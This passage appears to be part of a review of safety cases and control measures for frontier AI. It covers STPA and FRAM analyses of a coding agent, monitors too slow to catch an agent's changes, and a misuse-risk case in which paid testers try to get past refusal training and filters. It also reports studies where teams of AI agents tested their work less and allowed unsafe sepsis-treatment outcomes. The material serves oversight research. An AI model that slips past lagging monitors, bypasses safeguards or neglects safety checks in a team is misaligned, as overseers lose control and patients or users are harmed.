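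Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured discussion may miss, but accepts that other systematic methods might find them too. The study did not compare teams using different methods. It cites a Google pilot on the reliability of online services, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects behind at least four major incidents. The pilot suggests that the method doesn't take much staff time, but provides little evidence about AI agents.

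Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a coding agent inside a generic frontier AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They used three methods:

| Method | What it examines | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| STECA, a relative of STPA for early designs | Whether published plans say who controls what | Someone has authority to widen an agent's use, but the plans name nobody with authority to narrow it |
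| STPA | How commands could be unsafe | An order to stop the agent can arrive after the harm |
| FRAM | How ordinary variations combine | Controls can weaken together although none has failed |

The STECA result concerns what companies publish, and a company may have given someone that authority without saying so. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they could not confirm that any of the hazards occur in practice. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and they describe the results as candidates, not a complete list.

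### Safeguards that keep pace with the model

One constraint in that STPA study is that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual abilities and autonomy. If the safeguards fall behind, the company must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict what the model may do.

"At all times" is demanding, because a company knows the model's abilities only from its latest tests. If it tests every three months and needs another month to strengthen the safeguards, they must be strong enough for about four months of improvement beyond the last test. Buhl and colleagues suggest including such a margin in the safety case. Their sketch allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and software, plus a limited amount of extra training. Once the model's abilities exceed that margin, the company has to write a new case.

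A new model can suddenly make existing controls inadequate. Carlucci and colleagues point out that monitoring tuned to the old model may not suit its replacement, especially if staff start using the new one before testing is finished. Monitoring can also be too slow. If an agent makes one change a minute and the monitor takes half an hour to raise an alarm, the agent will have made 30 changes by then.

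The gap can also grow slowly. In the FRAM analysis, the same policies set the agent's permissions, the rules for reviewing its code and the thresholds for alarms. Pressure to work faster can loosen all three at once, so controls that look independent can fail from the same cause. A reviewer should therefore ask for the time from alarm to intervention, the number and age of exceptions to the rules, and the volume of AI-written code per human reviewer. The company's published safety policy is unlikely to contain any of these.

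As models improve, the central claim of the safety case has to change. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that tests of a model's abilities are enough while the model cannot cause a given harm. Once it can, the developer has to show that the safeguards work.

### From safeguard tests to an estimate of misuse risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through such an argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer wants to show that the assistant adds less than a set amount of risk from novices trying to cause large-scale harm. Its safeguards include training the model to refuse, filters on requests and answers, and account bans. The argument has five steps:

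1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would want.
2. Paid testers try to get answers from the safeguarded assistant, and the developer records how long they take.
3. The developer adds time for safeguards tested separately, such as account bans, and fits a curve to the results.
4. Experts estimate how many people make an attempt each year, how long they persist, how much harm a success does, and how likely success is without AI and with an assistant that has no safeguards.
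5. The developer uses the testers' times to estimate the risk with safeguards, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

The risk in each situation is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the harm from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long people persist. Safeguards change p(t). If someone needs ten weeks with an unprotected assistant, and getting round the safeguards takes another ten, that person's chance of success after 20 weeks is what it would otherwise have been after ten.

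As a made-up example, suppose half of those who try give up after 10 weeks and the other half after 30, and the safeguards double the time the work takes.

| Situation | Success within 10 weeks | Success within 30 weeks | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 5.5 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 30 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 2% | 11 |

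The assistant adds 24.5 successes without safeguards and 5.5 with them, so the safeguards remove 78% of the added risk. The paper's formula for the risk with no assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake. Applying the formula as printed would mean subtracting 30 from 11 and concluding that the assistant prevents harm.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and say that some are false, although a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. The weakest assumption is that each attempt is independent. Once one person publishes a way round the safeguards, everyone can use it, so test results may be misleading even if the testers are more skilled than a typical novice.

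The developer therefore keeps testing after release and promises to correct a dangerous weakness within a month. In a simulation where the safeguards suddenly stop working, the risk takes three months to pass the limit, so the developer has enough time. But the simulation assumes that the published method attracts no new attempts. If the number of attempts in the example doubled while the safeguards were down, there would be 60 successes instead of 11, and the assistant's added risk would be about ten times the original estimate. Clymer and colleagues also accept that a month is too long for harms that take only a few days to carry out.

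Much of the remaining evidence is expert judgement, including the claims that the requests are representative and that the assumptions are cautious. Clymer and colleagues say the model is a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Its output is too uncertain to treat as a measurement of risk, but the argument does compare the system with and without its controls, and it shows which figures a reviewer should challenge.

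### Teams of AI agents

Companies also run general-purpose models in teams, and a team may produce an unsafe result even if each agent behaves well. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams made from the same model, using five Claude models from Anthropic. A software team had one manager and eight programmers. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

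In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Treating only those 27 at $4,000 each, and discharging everyone else at $500, costs $1,445 a patient on average.

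Teams of agents tended to act less safely than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and five or less with the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at three points, and was 12 to 17 points with the other models. A developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests on one agent, or from the same team's behaviour on another task.

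The researchers then changed how the teams worked. These are the estimated gains on the sepsis task across the five models, compared with an ordinary team:

| Change | Gain in sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points, not statistically significant |
| Manager writes a safety specification | 15 points |
| One agent is named safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 points |

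Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. Combining a lead with a specification helped most reliably on both software tasks, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task. In ten consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead also helped the model with the clearest gap.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, which resembles the shirking Sagan warned of among guards. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and did less about the problems they found. Differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. This figure is somewhat uncertain because the AI that labelled these behaviours already knew how each run had turned out. There is stronger evidence that a safety lead helps,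 because the researchers introduced one and measured the result.

A higher score still doesn't prove that the program was better overall. A program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, but at four times the target cost. A safety case would also have to include the unnecessary treatments.

### Agents that share a resource

Agents may also work for different people who want the same thing. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving everyone with a separate agent for each person, in 77 scenarios and with up to five models. It usually ran each scenario 20 times. The results below are for Claude Opus 5, with agents that could message one another.

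| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, a single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

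The remedies differed between settings. A team lead told to put valuable jobs first helped with the computing budget. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised success from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's result. Communication sometimes made results worse. On the clinic runs that both kinds of team completed, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 70% with them.

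The researchers reran the group bookings that had failed. With no changes, 46% succeeded on the rerun. When only a lead could complete the booking, 47% succeeded, and when the agent had to read its messages before completing the booking, 73% did. Without the plain rerun for comparison, a developer might have credited the lead restriction with fixing nearly half the failures, though it had almost no effect. The message check improved on the plain rerun by about 28 points.

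Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios to create conflict, so these figures do not measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use. They are still good evidence that a control can work for one kind of shared resource and fail for another.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates one way this can happen. Nine agents chose between two services, one that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. If all nine chose the same service, at most six jobs could succeed. The researchers gave the agents in each group either the same number or nine different numbers. With two of the models, Sol and Gemini, individual agents chose each service at nearly the same rate either way, but the groups' results differed markedly. A test that measured only how often an agent chose each service would have missed this difference.

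### Weak evidence and fast-changing models

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that safety cases suit frontier AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that writing them harms researchers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Mylius reports that he also thinks companies are unlikely to produce cases that justify high confidence. Bowen and colleagues criticize safety cases because a developer who has made one convincing case can stop testing.

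The evidence that the argument carries over to general-purpose AI is thin. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) rated developers' possible safety arguments on practicality, strength and suitability for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets a limit of one in ten million a year on the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No practical amount of testing could show that a system meets this limit, so the claim would rest largely on judgement.

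Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case includes evidence gathered throughout development and stays open until the system is retired. This is a good answer to the charge that testing can stop, but a weaker one to the speed of change. If a review takes three months and a new model comes out every two months, the reviewers will always be assessing an old one. They could still examine claims that hold across versions, such as that the company retests its safeguards before every release and can withdraw a model within a day, and check the claims about each model in a shorter review.

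A safety case presumes that the system is unsafe, which also makes weak evidence a less serious objection. If the developer cannot support the claim that the system is safe, it should restrict the model or delay its release. That reduces risk only if someone has the authority to do it, and Carlucci and colleagues found nobody named as having that authority in the public plans they examined.
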